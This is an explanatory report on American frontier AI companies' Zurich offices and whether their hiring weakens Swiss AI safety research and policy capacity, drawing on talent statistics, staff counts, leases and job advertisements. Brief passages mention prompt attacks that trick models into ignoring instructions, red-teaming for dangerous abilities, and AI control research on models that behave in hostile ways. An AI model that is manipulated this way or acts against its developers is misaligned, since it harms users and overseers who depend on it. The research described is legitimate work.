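# Frontier AI company research offices in Zurich and their effect on Swiss AI safety research and policy capacity

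## Why Zurich matters for AI safety, and what the dispute is about

Zurich, Switzerland's largest city, is one of the main places in Europe where American technology companies do artificial intelligence research. Google, its laboratory Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all employ researchers there. These are frontier AI companies, meaning they train the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic arrived in late 2024. Anthropic's office, the newest, is still small. It had about 20 people in November 2026 and planned 150 jobs, according to *Mit diesen Megalöhnen lockt KI-Riese Anthropic in Zürich* (Benn, 2026).

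Frontier AI companies have opened offices near a large public university in Zurich and hire its graduates. People in Switzerland disagree about whether this helps or harms the country. This matters for AI safety because testing whether a powerful model is dangerous, and explaining the result to a government, requires people with much the same training as those who build the model, and a small country has few of them.

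### The universities and the talent pool

Switzerland has two federal institutes of technology, ETH Zurich and EPFL, which is in French-speaking Lausanne. Both specialise in science and engineering and answer to the national parliament, whereas most other Swiss universities belong to a canton, the Swiss equivalent of a state. ETH opened in 1855. EPFL was part of the local university until 1969, according to *ETH Domain* by the federal secretariat for education and research (SERI). The federal government pays EPFL alone nearly CHF 700 million a year, by SERI's figures from around 2019, so who benefits from the graduates is partly a question about public money. ETH has about 26,200 students, 55% of them from abroad, according to Study in Switzerland's *ETH Zürich*.

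The ETH AI Center links AI researchers across the university. It began in 2020 with 29 professors from seven departments, as ELLIS's *New centre for AI research opens at ETH Zurich* reported. It now has more than 120 professorships from all sixteen departments, plus five research groups from outside ETH. Its fellowship programme is much smaller, supporting 17 doctoral students and eight postdoctoral researchers in 2021, according to the ETH Foundation's *Sie forschen rund um KI* (2021). Companies recruit early-career researchers like these, and a handful of departures from a group of 25 would be noticeable. EPFL has its own AI Center, with over 100 professors.

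Swiss newspapers and promotion agencies often write that Switzerland has the world's highest density of highly trained AI specialists. Netzwoche's *Big Tech buhlt um die besten KI-Talente der Schweiz* (2026) opens with this claim and credits ETH and EPFL, but doesn't say how density was measured. The claim probably comes from the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI). Using records from the data company Zeki, Stanford HAI counted 110.5 "top AI authors and inventors" per 100,000 inhabitants in Switzerland in 2025, or about 9,980 people in total. Singapore had 109.5 per 100,000, the United States 64.8 and the United Kingdom 49.6.

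That figure relies on data from Zeki, which finds people through visible output such as papers, data sets and new models, and leaves out China. Only 43.6% of the Swiss group hold a doctorate, so "highly trained" is a loose description. The group also spans all of AI, including medical and hardware specialists, so the total does not show how many could do safety research. Stanford HAI does not split the Swiss total by employer, and a Google researcher in Zurich presumably counts the same as an ETH professor. If so, the companies' offices have raised the number that people cite to explain why the companies came.

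Other measures put other places first. fDi Intelligence found that Dublin leads Europe in AI specialists as a share of all software engineers, at 17%, while Zurich ranks third by headcount, with 5,800. Switzerland comes last of the fifteen countries in Stanford HAI's chart of AI patents granted per inhabitant in 2024, with 0.21 per 100,000 compared with 14.31 in South Korea. Switzerland still has an unusually large number of people producing AI research for its size, but even the region's promotion agency, Greater Zurich Area, calls the pool "small by global standards" in *Building tech world's secret R&D hub*.

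### Safety research, independence and policy capacity

AI safety research is technical work on making AI systems reliable, secure and controllable, and on testing whether they are. For example, a safety researcher might write thousands of hostile prompts to find out whether a chatbot will explain how to make a nerve agent, then work out why its refusals fail. Capabilities research aims to make models more powerful or more useful, for example by training a model on text and images together so that it can answer questions about a photograph.

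There is no sharp line between safety research and commercial AI research. A method that makes a model follow instructions more exactly makes it easier to control and also easier to sell. The two fields also require many of the same skills, so the same graduate can work in either.

Research is independent when no company that sells AI models decides its topic, its methods or whether the results are published. A doctoral student on a company scholarship can do independent research if the company has no say over the thesis, but a company employee cannot, however honest the work. For researchers with dual affiliation, who hold a university post and a company post at the same time, independence depends on which employer makes these decisions for a given project.

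Independence matters because the companies hold so much of the evidence about frontier models. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, and Stanford HAI notes that this growing secrecy limits outsiders' ability to audit development and check safety claims. That is a reason to want more researchers outside the companies, but it also gives ambitious safety researchers a reason to work inside them, since the strongest models are hard to study elsewhere.

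Policy capacity means the people, skills and access a country has for assessing AI systems and for writing and enforcing rules on them. For instance, the Swiss federal administration has had an interdepartmental working group on AI, listed in the OECD's catalogue of national policies. Such groups need members or advisers who understand the technology, and they draw on the same two institutes as everyone else. The Swiss government's *New record number of students and doctoral students* (2018) describes the institutes as educating urgently needed specialists for both industry and government authorities.

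### The two claims

Critics of the offices focus on that shared pool. In October 2026 the newspaper NZZ described American companies' recruitment of Swiss-trained AI talent as a brain drain. Andreas Krause, who heads the ETH AI Center, told the paper that a large share of its graduates join big technology companies. He argued that control of the technology ends up in the United States when the best people work for American groups. ICTjournal's *Les géants américains de la tech à l'assaut des talents suisses* (2026) reports that Pascal Kaufmann, a founding member of the ETH Circle, said it is extremely hard to win over a candidate when an American group thirty metres away offers several times the salary.

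Economists call it crowding out when one employer's hiring raises pay or absorbs people so that others cannot hire. Anthropic advertised Zurich salaries of CHF 280,000 to 680,000 in spring 2026, while an AI engineer in Switzerland earns about CHF 113,600 on average, according to figures Benn collected. This compares specialist research posts with ordinary engineering jobs, so it overstates the premium for any one person, but the gap is large enough that some of it would remain even after a substantial correction.

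Krause was talking about digital sovereignty and Kaufmann about hiring in the Swiss AI industry. Neither mentioned safety research, but their argument can be extended to it. If a Swiss company cannot match the offers, a university group that studies model failures is even less able to, and a federal office in Bern less still. On this view, the offices hire the few people who could do independent safety work or advise the government.

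Schneier on Security's *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* makes a related argument about universities in general, warning that losing researchers to industry weakens independent critique and ethical scrutiny. It cites a model based on nearly seven million papers, in which highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times likelier to move to industry in the following year than researchers ten years in with average citations. These groups differ widely in both career length and citations, so the factor of 100 doesn't measure how many people leave, but it does suggest that universities lose the young researchers they would most like to keep.

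Defenders of the offices argue that without them, more Swiss graduates would go abroad. Netzwoche reports that Swiss graduates who join American technology companies do so either in the Swiss branches or directly in the United States. The defenders also point to spillovers, the benefits that one employer's presence brings to others nearby. In their view, graduates who stay in Zurich remain within reach of Swiss colleagues, learn to work on systems that no Swiss university could afford to build, and bring local researchers contacts and problems worth working on. Some may later leave to teach, start a company or join a public body.

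The arrival of OpenAI and Anthropic prompted a good deal of optimism. In Swissinfo's *How US heavyweights can help grow the Swiss AI sector*, the business consultant Alexander Brunner called the tie with the American AI industry a "symbiotic relationship", and Marcel Salathé, co-director of EPFL's AI Center, hoped the newcomers would spread to French-speaking Switzerland. According to the same article, OpenAI hired three researchers away from Google DeepMind in Zurich, so at least some of the recruiting moves people between frontier companies rather than out of universities.

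Almost everyone quoted on either side has a stake in the dispute. Kaufmann competes with the companies for staff, Greater Zurich Area exists to attract the companies, and the heads of university AI centres stand to lose graduates and gain partners. Their statements are good evidence of what the arguments are, but much weaker evidence of how large either effect is. The NZZ wrote that no exact figures exist on how many graduates go to the big companies.

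### Three losses under one name

Part of the disagreement comes from the phrase "brain drain", which people use for at least three things. Trained people may leave Switzerland. They may leave universities and public bodies for companies, though not necessarily leave Switzerland. Or they may leave safety research for capabilities research, which can happen inside a single company. The NZZ's complaint does not quite fit any of these. The newspaper counts a graduate who joins Google's Zurich office as lost to foreign countries, although she still lives in Zurich and it is control over her work that has gone abroad.

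Mira, a hypothetical graduate, came to ETH from Poland and wrote a doctoral thesis on how attackers trick language models into ignoring their instructions. She joins the Zurich office of a frontier AI company to work on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. ETH loses a researcher and safety research loses a specialist, but Switzerland keeps a highly skilled resident who had no family ties to the country and might well have left. If the company puts her in its safety team instead, safety research keeps her, but her work is no longer independent.

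Even this accounting depends on an assumption about the counterfactual, which is what Mira would have done without the offices. In every row of the table, she takes a pretraining job in Zurich, and only the counterfactual changes.

| Without the Zurich office, Mira would have | Switzerland | Swiss universities and public bodies | Safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| stayed at ETH to work on AI safety | no change | loss | loss |
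| advised the federal administration on AI rules | no change | loss | no change |
| joined a pretraining team in London | gain | no change | no change |
| joined a safety team in California | gain | no change | loss |

In all four rows, an observer in Zurich sees a new PhD graduate move from ETH to a company office, so even a complete count of such moves cannot settle the dispute. The critics are right about independent research and policy if most people in Mira's position resemble the first two rows. If most resemble the third, Swiss institutions lose little to the offices and the country benefits overall.

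Two further complications apply to every row. ETH recruits from all over the world, so it may fill Mira's place with another good candidate, in which case the loss is only the difference between the two. Some students may also choose Zurich because the companies are there, so without the offices Mira might never have left Poland.

Migration figures give some evidence on the first meaning of brain drain. Stanford HAI put Switzerland's net flow of top AI authors and inventors in 2025 at 0.25 on a twelve-month average, which is practically zero. Middle East AI News' *UAE, Saudi Arabia leadership highlighted in Stanford AI Index* reports that LinkedIn data placed Switzerland fifth in the world for net AI talent migration that year. Neither figure suggests that Switzerland is losing AI specialists on balance. But in a net figure, an engineer who moves to Switzerland to join Google offsets an ETH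 graduate who leaves, and the offices may be the reason the balance is not negative.

Defenders of the offices argue that researchers would otherwise have left Switzerland. Stanford HAI found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States fell by 89% between 2017 and 2025, including a drop of 80% in the last year alone. If California has become a less likely destination, the defenders' assumption is weaker than it was when OpenAI and Anthropic arrived in Zurich. However, the figures cover people moving from all countries, and London remains an option, since more AI researchers and developers moved to the United Kingdom than left it in 2025.

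Nobody can observe what would have happened without the offices, so the evidence is indirect. Company announcements, leases and staff numbers show how large the offices are, and job advertisements and published papers give some idea of how much of the work is safety research. Economic studies of other places show how high-paying research employers tend to affect local labour markets. Graduate surveys and career records trace where people from ETH and EPFL go, and the histories of Swiss safety groups and companies show who stayed and who left. Funding records show what the companies give local researchers. Government and lobbying records bear on whether Switzerland has the people to assess AI systems for itself.

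## Company announcements, leases and staff numbers: how large the offices are

Google employs about 5,000 people in Switzerland, while Anthropic has about 20 in Zurich. No total is public for Microsoft's newer AI team or OpenAI's office, only the names of the first three people each company hired. An employer of thousands can change a local labour market in ways that an employer of 20 can't, so it matters which company people mean when they talk about a brain drain, though newspapers tend to treat the four together.

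The companies publish little. Most of the numbers come from journalists, who got them from property agents, unnamed insiders or LinkedIn, where people list their own jobs.

### Google: from two employees to 5,000

Google intended its Zurich office for engineering from the start. Its jobs page advertised for engineers to staff a new European centre there, with the same scope of work and hiring standards as its other engineering offices (Google, 2004). *Going out of our way to find the right people*, a Google blog post from May 2004, said that many Europeans seemed pleased to be able to work for Google without moving to California. Defenders of the offices make much the same argument today. But the post gave no figures, and some of those Europeans would presumably have stayed in Europe anyway and worked for somebody else.

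Google's Zurich office began with two employees on Limmatquai, in the city centre. Eric Tholomé, one of the site's directors, told Worldcrunch that Google had 100 employees in the city when he arrived in 2007. Swissinfo's *"Zoogler" revolution gains momentum* (2008) reports that the number passed 400 in October 2008, double that of a year earlier. Swissinfo's *Life inside Google's new Sihlpost office* puts it at around 2,000 twelve years after the opening, so in 2016. *Google expanding in Zurich*, by Switzerland Global Enterprise, the national export and investment promotion agency, gives 4,000 for 2019. Greater Zurich Area's *Google in Greater Zurich* gives around 5,000 people of 85 nationalities after twenty years in the city, so in about 2024. Nearly all of these are round numbers, and they probably all come from Google, since nobody else would be in a position to count.

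On these figures, Google added about 2,000 people in the three years to 2019, about 1,000 in the next five, and roughly none since. Most of its expansion in Zurich came before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and well before OpenAI or Anthropic had an office in the city. If a large American employer crowds out Swiss universities, the effect should already have been visible in the 2010s, and a comparison of Swiss research before and after late 2024 would miss it.

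Google's total staff count in Zurich is a poor guide to the size of its AI research there, because employees also work on Search, YouTube, Google Cloud and cybersecurity. Greater Zurich Area describes the site as a kind of miniature Google because so many product areas have people there. According to Swissinfo, a dedicated AI research team has worked in Zurich since June 2016. Its first task was to apply machine learning to products such as Search, Translate and Photos, so even this team did product work as well as research. Google appears never to have published a figure for its researchers in Zurich, and there is no public basis for choosing between, say, one employee in twenty (250 people) and one in five (1,000).

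In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind, the London laboratory it had bought in 2014, and Google Brain, a research group with members in Zurich, into Google DeepMind. The Zurich researchers became DeepMind staff without changing employer or city, and press biographies often apply the new name to their earlier years as well. For example, Davies, in *Anthropic poaches Google DeepMind talent to lead new European office*, credits Neil Houlsby with ten years at Google DeepMind, although the unit was less than two years old when he left. Dating DeepMind's presence in Zurich from such biographies would put its start most of a decade too early.

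Google has also been cutting jobs. It laid off more than 200 people in Switzerland in 2023, and staff responded with protests and a walkout. *Google expands voluntary exit offers to Europe, Canada and Japan* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that in mid-June 2026 Google offered Swiss employees money to leave voluntarily. It offered one month's pay for each year worked, up to a full year's salary, and the first people left in August. At least four people in one team of roughly 50 signed up, or about 8%, but this share can't be applied to the whole site because it comes from a single team and the scheme covered only some divisions.

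Trend's *Google verlängert Abfindungsangebote für Beschäftigte* (2026) reports that Google confirmed the programme but did not disclose how many people had accepted, and links the cuts to the cost of building data centres. IT Reseller's *Google weitet freiwilliges Abfindungsprogramm auch auf die Schweiz aus* (2026) adds only that several Swiss employees had taken the offer. The figure of 5,000 may therefore now be slightly too high.

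Google did not extend the offer to DeepMind staff, according to the three people who described the Swiss scheme to Reuters. It was paying other employees to leave while keeping the researchers whom critics of the offices most want to see elsewhere. No report traces where the engineers who left went, so it is unknown whether they brought Switzerland any of the spillovers that defenders describe.

### Microsoft and OpenAI: three names each

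Microsoft already had a research laboratory in Zurich when it set up its newer AI team. Marc Pollefeys, who is also a professor at ETH, led the older laboratory's work on computer vision and mixed reality, which overlays digital images on a person's real surroundings. The laboratory's staff numbers do not seem to be public.

The newer team dates from February 2025 and belongs to Microsoft AI, the division run by Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010. Fortune (2025) reported that Suleyman had hired three former Google researchers for a new Zurich office: Marco Tagliasacchi, Zalán Borsos and Matthias Minderer. Tagliasacchi and Borsos had led work on Audio Overviews, a Google tool that generates podcasts. Windows Central's *Microsoft AI CEO headhunted 3 former colleagues from Google DeepMind* reports that all three introduced themselves as founding members of the office. They are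 the only staff there who have been publicly counted. Stanciuc reports that Microsoft offered buyouts to 60,000 employees in late October 2026, but it is unclear whether any of them worked in Zurich.

OpenAI announced slightly earlier, on 4 December 2024, that three leading researchers would work in a new Zurich office, as Bluewin's *Company behind ChatGPT opens office in Zurich* (2024) reported from the Swiss news agency SDA. They were Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai, who had worked together for years and helped develop the Vision Transformer, according to The Decoder. This design lets a neural network process an image in pieces, much as a language model processes words. Greater Zurich Area's *OpenAI opens subsidiary in Zurich* adds that they came from DeepMind's Zurich office and that, according to an internal memo obtained by Wired, they were to lead the new one.

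OpenAI's other European offices, in Dublin, London, Paris and Brussels, did less technical development than Zurich, according to heise online's *OpenAI opens office in Switzerland*. Zurich was thus an unusual branch for the company. OpenAI built it around a particular research team, which also made the office fragile.

By late June 2025, Meta had hired all three founders for its effort to build AI that is smarter than humans, and an OpenAI spokeswoman had confirmed that they had left, according to OODA Loop's *Meta Poaches Three OpenAI Researchers*. The office was then less than seven months old. TBPN Digest (2025), dated 26 June, treats the three as the entire Zurich office, but it gets Zhai's name wrong, so it is poor evidence that nobody else worked there.

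Since then, OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a headcount for Zurich, publicly named a new head there or announced a closure. It may have rebuilt the team or kept only a few people. Its current research presence in the city is harder to establish than that of the other three companies.

### Anthropic: 20 people and room for 150

Anthropic announced in mid-February 2025 that Houlsby would lead a new Zurich office. He told Davies that he was already building a team, so some hiring may have begun in late 2024. The office was the company's third in Europe and eighth worldwide, according to the announcement published by Greater Zurich Area. In May 2026 Anthropic (2026) still listed Zurich among its five European offices, with a sixth planned in Milan. Neither of these company statements includes a staff number.

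The figure of 20 comes from LinkedIn, where the Tages-Anzeiger, a Zurich daily, found in November 2026 that around 20 people described themselves as working on AI development for Anthropic in Zurich. About half had joined the company in the previous six months. Inside IT's *Anthropic mietet 150 Arbeitsplätze in Zürich* (2026) reports both findings. *US-Tech-Gigant Anthropic krallt sich Zürcher Prestigebau* (Hogg, 2026) gives Anthropic's worldwide staff as 5,000, so these 20 people make up about 0.4% of the company.

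The Tages-Anzeiger also reported that Anthropic had rented about 2,500 square metres in the Fraumünsterpost, a former main post office beside the river Limmat. Its sources for the tenant's name were unidentified people familiar with the letting. Property specialists told the paper that the space would hold around 150 workstations. The owner is renovating the building and expects the offices to be usable in the first half of 2027.

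Anthropic declined to comment on its plans, and it is unknown how many people it wants to employ in Zurich, according to Netzwoche's *Anthropic mietet Büros für rund 150 Arbeitsplätze in Zürich* (2025, updated November 2026). The press sometimes refers to "150 planned jobs", as Benn's article on Anthropic's pay does, but this is a misreading or at least an unsupported inference. The German word *Arbeitsplatz* means both a job and a desk, so an estimate of how many desks fit on a floor can easily be misreported as a hiring plan.

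Hogg, Inside IT and Netzwoche all based their stories about the lease on the same Tages-Anzeiger report, so they don't independently confirm it. However, the property firm Colliers had announced earlier in November that it had let about 2,500 square metres in the building to an international technology company, which it did not name. In December Disney applied to convert three other floors with about 3,650 square metres, according to Bilanz's *Mickey Maus zieht in die Zürcher Fraumünsterpost* (2026). Together the two tenants would take roughly 6,150 square metres, which is close to the total office space of about 6,100 given by Colliers. The size of the lease is therefore well supported. The reported name of the tenant is probably right, but it still depends on unnamed sources.

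| Company | Start in Zurich | Latest public staff figure | Origin of the figure | Research staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, with Google DeepMind | 2004; AI research team from June 2016 | about 5,000 in Switzerland, November 2026 | press: Stanciuc, from Reuters | no figure |
| Microsoft | older laboratory; new AI team in February 2025 | no total; three founding members of the AI team | the hires themselves, via Windows Central | no figure |
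| OpenAI | December 2024 | no total; three founders, all gone by late June 2025 | company announcement, via Bluewin; departures via OODA Loop | no figure |
| Anthropic | announced February 2025 | about 20, November 2026 | LinkedIn profiles, via Inside IT | most or all of the 20, by their own description |

### Desks, profiles and researchers

Floor space, which owners, agents and planning offices record as well as tenants, gives only a rough estimate of the missing staff numbers. Disney's application works out at about 19 square metres per workplace and the estimate for Anthropic at about 17. Apple has reportedly rented 9,500 square metres in the Altstetten district, which a property analyst thought would hold 500 to 700 workplaces, according to Inside IT's *Apple bezieht Grossbüro in Zürich* (2026). That is 14 to 19 square metres each. At the same range, Anthropic's floors would hold about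 130 to 185 people.

A bigger problem is that companies rent space for the staff they hope to have. Google is the best local example. In 2016 Swissinfo predicted that Google's new offices would bring its Zurich workforce to as many as 5,000. The workforce was 4,000 three years later and reached 5,000 only by about 2024. An estimate of the 2016 headcount based on that year's floor plans would have been two and a half times the actual number.

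Anthropic could also take a while to fill its 150 desks. If about ten people joined in the six months to November 2026, the office would need another six and a half years at that pace, or about a year and a half if it kept doubling every six months. The actual time could fall outside this range, and because the office has only 20 people, a few hires more or fewer would change these estimates a lot.

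Empty desks would also cost Anthropic little compared with salaries. At the CHF 800 per square metre that Colliers asks for other space in the building, Anthropic would pay about CHF 2 million a year, or a little over CHF 13,000 per workplace. The rent per workplace is less than 5% of the lowest salary the company advertised in Zurich in spring 2026. Anthropic can therefore afford to rent far more room than it needs, so the lease is evidence of ambition but only weak evidence of future staff numbers.

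The number of desks also doesn't show how many of the staff are researchers. Anthropic's team in Milan works largely with business customers, and a larger Zurich office could have sales staff, lawyers and recruiters on the same floors as researchers. Nobody outside the company knows the planned mix of staff.

LinkedIn counts have different faults because they rely on how people describe themselves. Some researchers have no profile or don't update it for months, so a count can miss a new arrival and still include someone who has left. Such errors matter more for an office of 20 than for one of 5,000. The Tages-Anzeiger looked for people who said they worked in AI development, so its total would leave out administrative and commercial staff. Its figure of 20 is therefore a fair rough estimate of Anthropic's technical team in Zurich, but possibly too low for the whole office. Job titles are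 rarely enough to separate researchers from engineers, because several AI companies call both "member of technical staff".

Company figures can also mislead readers about research activity. Since 2016, Apple has given the same figure for its staff in Switzerland, about 600. According to Inside IT, this refers mainly to marketing and sales staff, many of them in Apple's four Swiss shops. But Apple has done research and development in Zurich since it bought the start-up Faceshift in 2015, and in October 2026 it was advertising about 20 research and development posts there, mostly in machine learning.

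Apple and Meta recruit from the same pool as the four frontier companies in this dispute. Meta secured 10,000 square metres in a new building on the lake in 2025 and spent about CHF 4 million converting two floors in Sihlcity, a commercial complex in the south of the city, according to Hogg. At the conversion rates above, the lakeside site alone could hold 500 to 700 people, several times as many as Anthropic's new floors. Disney has also had a research laboratory in Zurich since 2008, which works closely with ETH. If OpenAI and Anthropic closed their Zurich offices, an ETH graduate could still apply to several American companies in the city for a well-paid research job. This weakens the case for blaming any single office for what universities lose.

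### Companies hired first from one another

Public sources say more about who joined the new offices than about how many people work there. The announcements name seven people, all from Google DeepMind: Beyer, Kolesnikov and Zhai went to OpenAI, Tagliasacchi, Borsos and Minderer to Microsoft, and Houlsby to Anthropic. Three of the seven later moved to Meta. That makes ten known job changes in about seven months, all from one company to another.

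Apple had already done the same by early 2024, when the Financial Times reported that it had hired several AI specialists from Google for what the paper called a secret laboratory in Zurich. AI companies also recruit from each other outside Switzerland. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes how Google lost two prominent researchers in a single month, Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic.

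None of these moves by itself took anyone from a Swiss university. Houlsby's move from Google to Anthropic did not change the number of researchers at ETH, or in Switzerland if he lived in Zurich before and after. The three founders of OpenAI's office who moved to Meta may have stayed in Zurich, but the reports don't say where they would work.

The seven names show how the offices began, but they are a biased sample of whom the offices hired afterwards. Press releases name senior people whose reputation attracts others, and a company is unlikely to issue one about a 28-year-old who has just finished a doctorate. The ten or so people who joined Anthropic in the six months to November 2026 could have come from anywhere.

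A move between companies can also affect a university indirectly. Suppose a researcher at Google DeepMind in Zurich leaves for OpenAI, and Google fills the vacancy with a postdoctoral researcher from ETH. ETH then loses a researcher because OpenAI opened an office in Zurich, although OpenAI hired no one from ETH and press reports would not link the two events. Economists call this a vacancy chain. It ends when an employer leaves a post empty or fills it with someone who is unemployed, has just graduated or comes from abroad.

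Moves among the companies' Zurich offices cancel out in their combined headcount, so if the total grows, the additional people must have come from universities, other Swiss employers or other countries. This growth gives a rough sense of how many people universities lose, but not a strict upper limit, because the companies also replace people who leave Zurich. Anthropic had about 20 technical staff after some 21 months. Even if all but Houlsby came directly from Swiss universities, or their old employers replaced them with people from there, the universities would have lost about 19 people, or about one a month.

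One person a month is a small loss for Swiss AI research as a whole, which has more than 120 professorships in the ETH AI Center alone. But filling all 150 desks would take about 130 more people, roughly five times as many as the ETH AI Center's fellowship programme supported in 2021. It is unknown how many would come from Swiss universities, though losing even two members would be noticeable in a small safety group.

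## Job advertisements and research output: how much of the work is safety research

Most jobs that frontier AI companies advertise in Zurich are not in safety research. Google DeepMind and Microsoft recruit some safety specialists there, mainly to make their own products safer. Anthropic describes its whole mission in terms of safety, but the four Zurich jobs on its careers page in April 2026 were for building models and defending the company against hackers. A safety researcher who leaves a university group for one of these offices may therefore stop doing safety research.

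Companies rarely publish what each employee does, so job advertisements are the best public evidence. Most advertisements contain some safety language, so this section classifies jobs as safety or capabilities research by their main tasks rather than by the team's name or the company's mission. Capabilities research here includes preparing training data and running the computers. Product jobs involve selling models or setting them up for customers. Mixed jobs give safety and capabilities similar weight. Jobs protecting a company's own network from intruders fit none of these classes, so they are counted separately as company security.

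### Anthropic: building models and guarding the company

In April 2026, Anthropic's vacancy list, *Join our team*, had one Zurich job in pretraining, one in post-training and two for security incident managers. The pretraining job was already listed in March, and Anthropic (2026) was still advertising it in July.

Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Research Scientist, Pre-training* describes a growing Zurich team that works mainly on multimodal capabilities, the ability to handle images, sound and other material besides text. New staff would design model architectures, prepare large datasets and spread training across thousands of specialised chips. Five of the six sample projects are ordinary capabilities work. The sixth, visualising a model's internal workings, comes close to interpretability research, which tries to explain how a model arrives at its outputs.

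Post-training is harder to classify. In this later stage, a company turns a raw model into one that follows instructions and declines dangerous requests. Anthropic's advertisement for a *Research Engineer, Production Model Post-Training* gives the purpose as better capabilities, alignment and safety, where alignment means getting a model to act as its developers intend. One of the methods is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns from people's ratings of its answers. Engineers can use it to teach a model to write better spreadsheet formulas or to refuse a request for instructions to make a nerve agent, so the job mixes capabilities and safety work. Anthropic requires skill in Python and large computing systems, but lists an interest in AI safety as optional.

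The security jobs matter for safety, but they don't add to AI safety research. Anthropic's *Senior/Staff Security Engineer, Threat Intelligence* would track the government-backed and criminal hackers most likely to attack the company. This work is useful because hackers who stole a powerful model could strip out its safeguards, but it requires knowledge of hackers rather than of how models fail.

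In September 2026 Anthropic advertised for a *Research Engineer, Cybersecurity RL (Reinforcement Learning)* (2026) in Zurich. In April it had listed this kind of job only in San Francisco and New York. The engineer would train models to respond to break-ins and repair software flaws. Under the rule above, this is capabilities research because it aims to make models more skilled. The purpose is protective, but a model that is good at finding flaws to repair may also be good at finding flaws to exploit.

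Anthropic called its Zurich office "research-focused" when it announced its international expansion in 2025. By June 2026 it was also advertising a product job there, for a technical adviser to help large companies see the value of Claude, its AI model, before they bought it (Anthropic, 2026).

### Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI

Google DeepMind has the clearest record of recruiting for safety in Zurich. Its Gemini Safety team is responsible for the behaviour of the company's main models. The company was recruiting for this team by December 2024 (*Research Engineer, Gemini Safety*), again by April 2025 (*Machine Learning Engineer, Gemini Safety*), and on 18 March 2026 (*Research Scientist, Gemini Safety*).

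The scientist's tasks include making Gemini harder to manipulate, especially where abuse could do serious damage, and designing tests to find where its behaviour falls short. Google DeepMind requires a doctorate or equivalent experience, as well as significant experience of post-training language models. Safety experience is helpful but not required. Mira, the hypothetical graduate who wrote her thesis on attacks against language models, might therefore lose this job to someone from a capabilities team, in which case safety research would gain a researcher without ETH losing one.

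Google DeepMind's other Zurich jobs are in capabilities. In *Research Scientist, Frontier AI, DeepMind* (2026), the company sought someone with 15 years' experience of leading research to lead work on its next multimodal models. Until January 2026 it also sought an engineer to teach Gemini to design slides, posters and advertisements.

On 27 October 2026 Microsoft AI's *Careers* listed eight jobs open to people in Zurich. Three were safety jobs by title: Multimodal Safety, Production Safety and Safety Post-training. Microsoft AI's *Member of Technical Staff, AI Safety Post-Training* describes the last as developing safety methods and tests for the models behind Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. However, all three jobs were also open in London, New York and Mountain View in California, so Microsoft could fill them without hiring anyone in Zurich. The only two jobs reserved for Zurich were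 in pretraining data and inference (running a finished model to answer users).

Microsoft's earlier advertisements were for capabilities work. In January 2026, Microsoft AI posted *Member of Technical Staff, AI Multimodal*, for researchers with a strong publication record. Another advertisement, *Member of Technical Staff, AI Data*, was for an engineer in Zurich to help build what the company hoped would be the world's largest multimodal dataset.

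OpenAI told The Decoder in December 2024 that its Zurich unit would at first do multimodal research. Its 2026 advertisements for the city include two customer-facing jobs. The *Forward Deployed Engineer* would install models for important customers. The *Strategic Delivery Lead, International Public Sector*, who could be based in London, Zurich or Munich, would help governments adopt OpenAI's products and needs at least ten years' experience in fields such as public-sector consulting. A federal office preparing to assess such products might want to hire someone with the same experience.

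| Company | Job in Zurich | Date | Required experience | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | pretraining | March to July 2026 | bachelor's degree; large machine-learning systems | capabilities |
| Anthropic | production post-training | April and May 2026 | bachelor's degree or equivalent; Python, large computing systems | mixed |
| Anthropic | cybersecurity reinforcement learning | 7 September 2026 | machine learning and cybersecurity | capabilities |
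| Anthropic | four jobs in incident response and threat intelligence | March to June 2026 | for threat intelligence, work against sophisticated attackers | company security |
| Anthropic | applied AI adviser | 10 June 2026 | technical and customer-facing skills | product |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini Safety scientist | 18 March 2026 | doctorate or equivalent; post-training | safety |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier AI scientist | 16 June 2026 | doctorate or equivalent; 15 years leading research | capabilities |
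| Google DeepMind | visual design engineer | until 19 January 2026 | bachelor's degree or equivalent; machine learning | capabilities |
| Microsoft AI | three safety jobs | 27 October 2026 | titles only | safety |
| Microsoft AI | pretraining data, inference, two in data engineering | 27 October 2026 | titles only | capabilities |
| Microsoft AI | platform for evaluating models | 27 October 2026 | titles only | mixed |
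| OpenAI | public-sector delivery lead | June 2026 | ten years in public-sector or technology projects | product |
| OpenAI | forward deployed engineer | July 2026 | – | product |

Of the 21 jobs in the table, four are in safety, eight in capabilities, two mixed, three in product and four in company security, so safety accounts for about one in five. Adding eight Microsoft jobs from earlier in 2026, all in capabilities, would lower that to about one in seven. Neither figure shows the share of staff who work on safety, because a company can hire several people through one advertisement or nobody at all.

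### Safety jobs in London and California

The same companies advertise a wider range of safety work elsewhere. In April 2026, Anthropic was advertising for alignment researchers in San Francisco and London. In San Francisco, it was also advertising for interpretability researchers and staff for its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities. Jobs in Safeguards, the department that deals with misuse, were mainly in San Francisco, New York, Washington and London.

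In an advertisement from early 2026, Anthropic gave even London lower priority than San Francisco for growing its alignment team. It told London applicants that the team's hub was in San Francisco and that they might hear nothing unless they were an unusually strong fit. The work included AI control, which tries to keep a model harmless even if it behaves in unexpected or hostile ways, and deliberately training misaligned models to study how misalignment arises.

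Google DeepMind divides its work in a similar way. In summer 2026 it advertised for a *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026) in London, and then for a job with the same title in California. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. A more senior post, *Senior Staff Research Scientist, Gemini Safety Post-Training, DeepMind* (2026), was open in London or Mountain View but not in Zurich. Microsoft's job in frontier risk and alignment was open in the same three cities as its other safety jobs, but not in Zurich. OpenAI based its *Researcher, Multimodal Safety* job in San Francisco, although it had founded its Zurich office to do multimodal research.

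Most safety jobs advertised in Zurich therefore concern the behaviour of current products, while the companies recruit elsewhere for research on severe risks from future systems. This weakens the defenders' argument that the offices keep people in Switzerland. An ETH graduate who wants to work on AI control at Anthropic or Google DeepMind would probably have to move to London or California, or take a Zurich job in something else.

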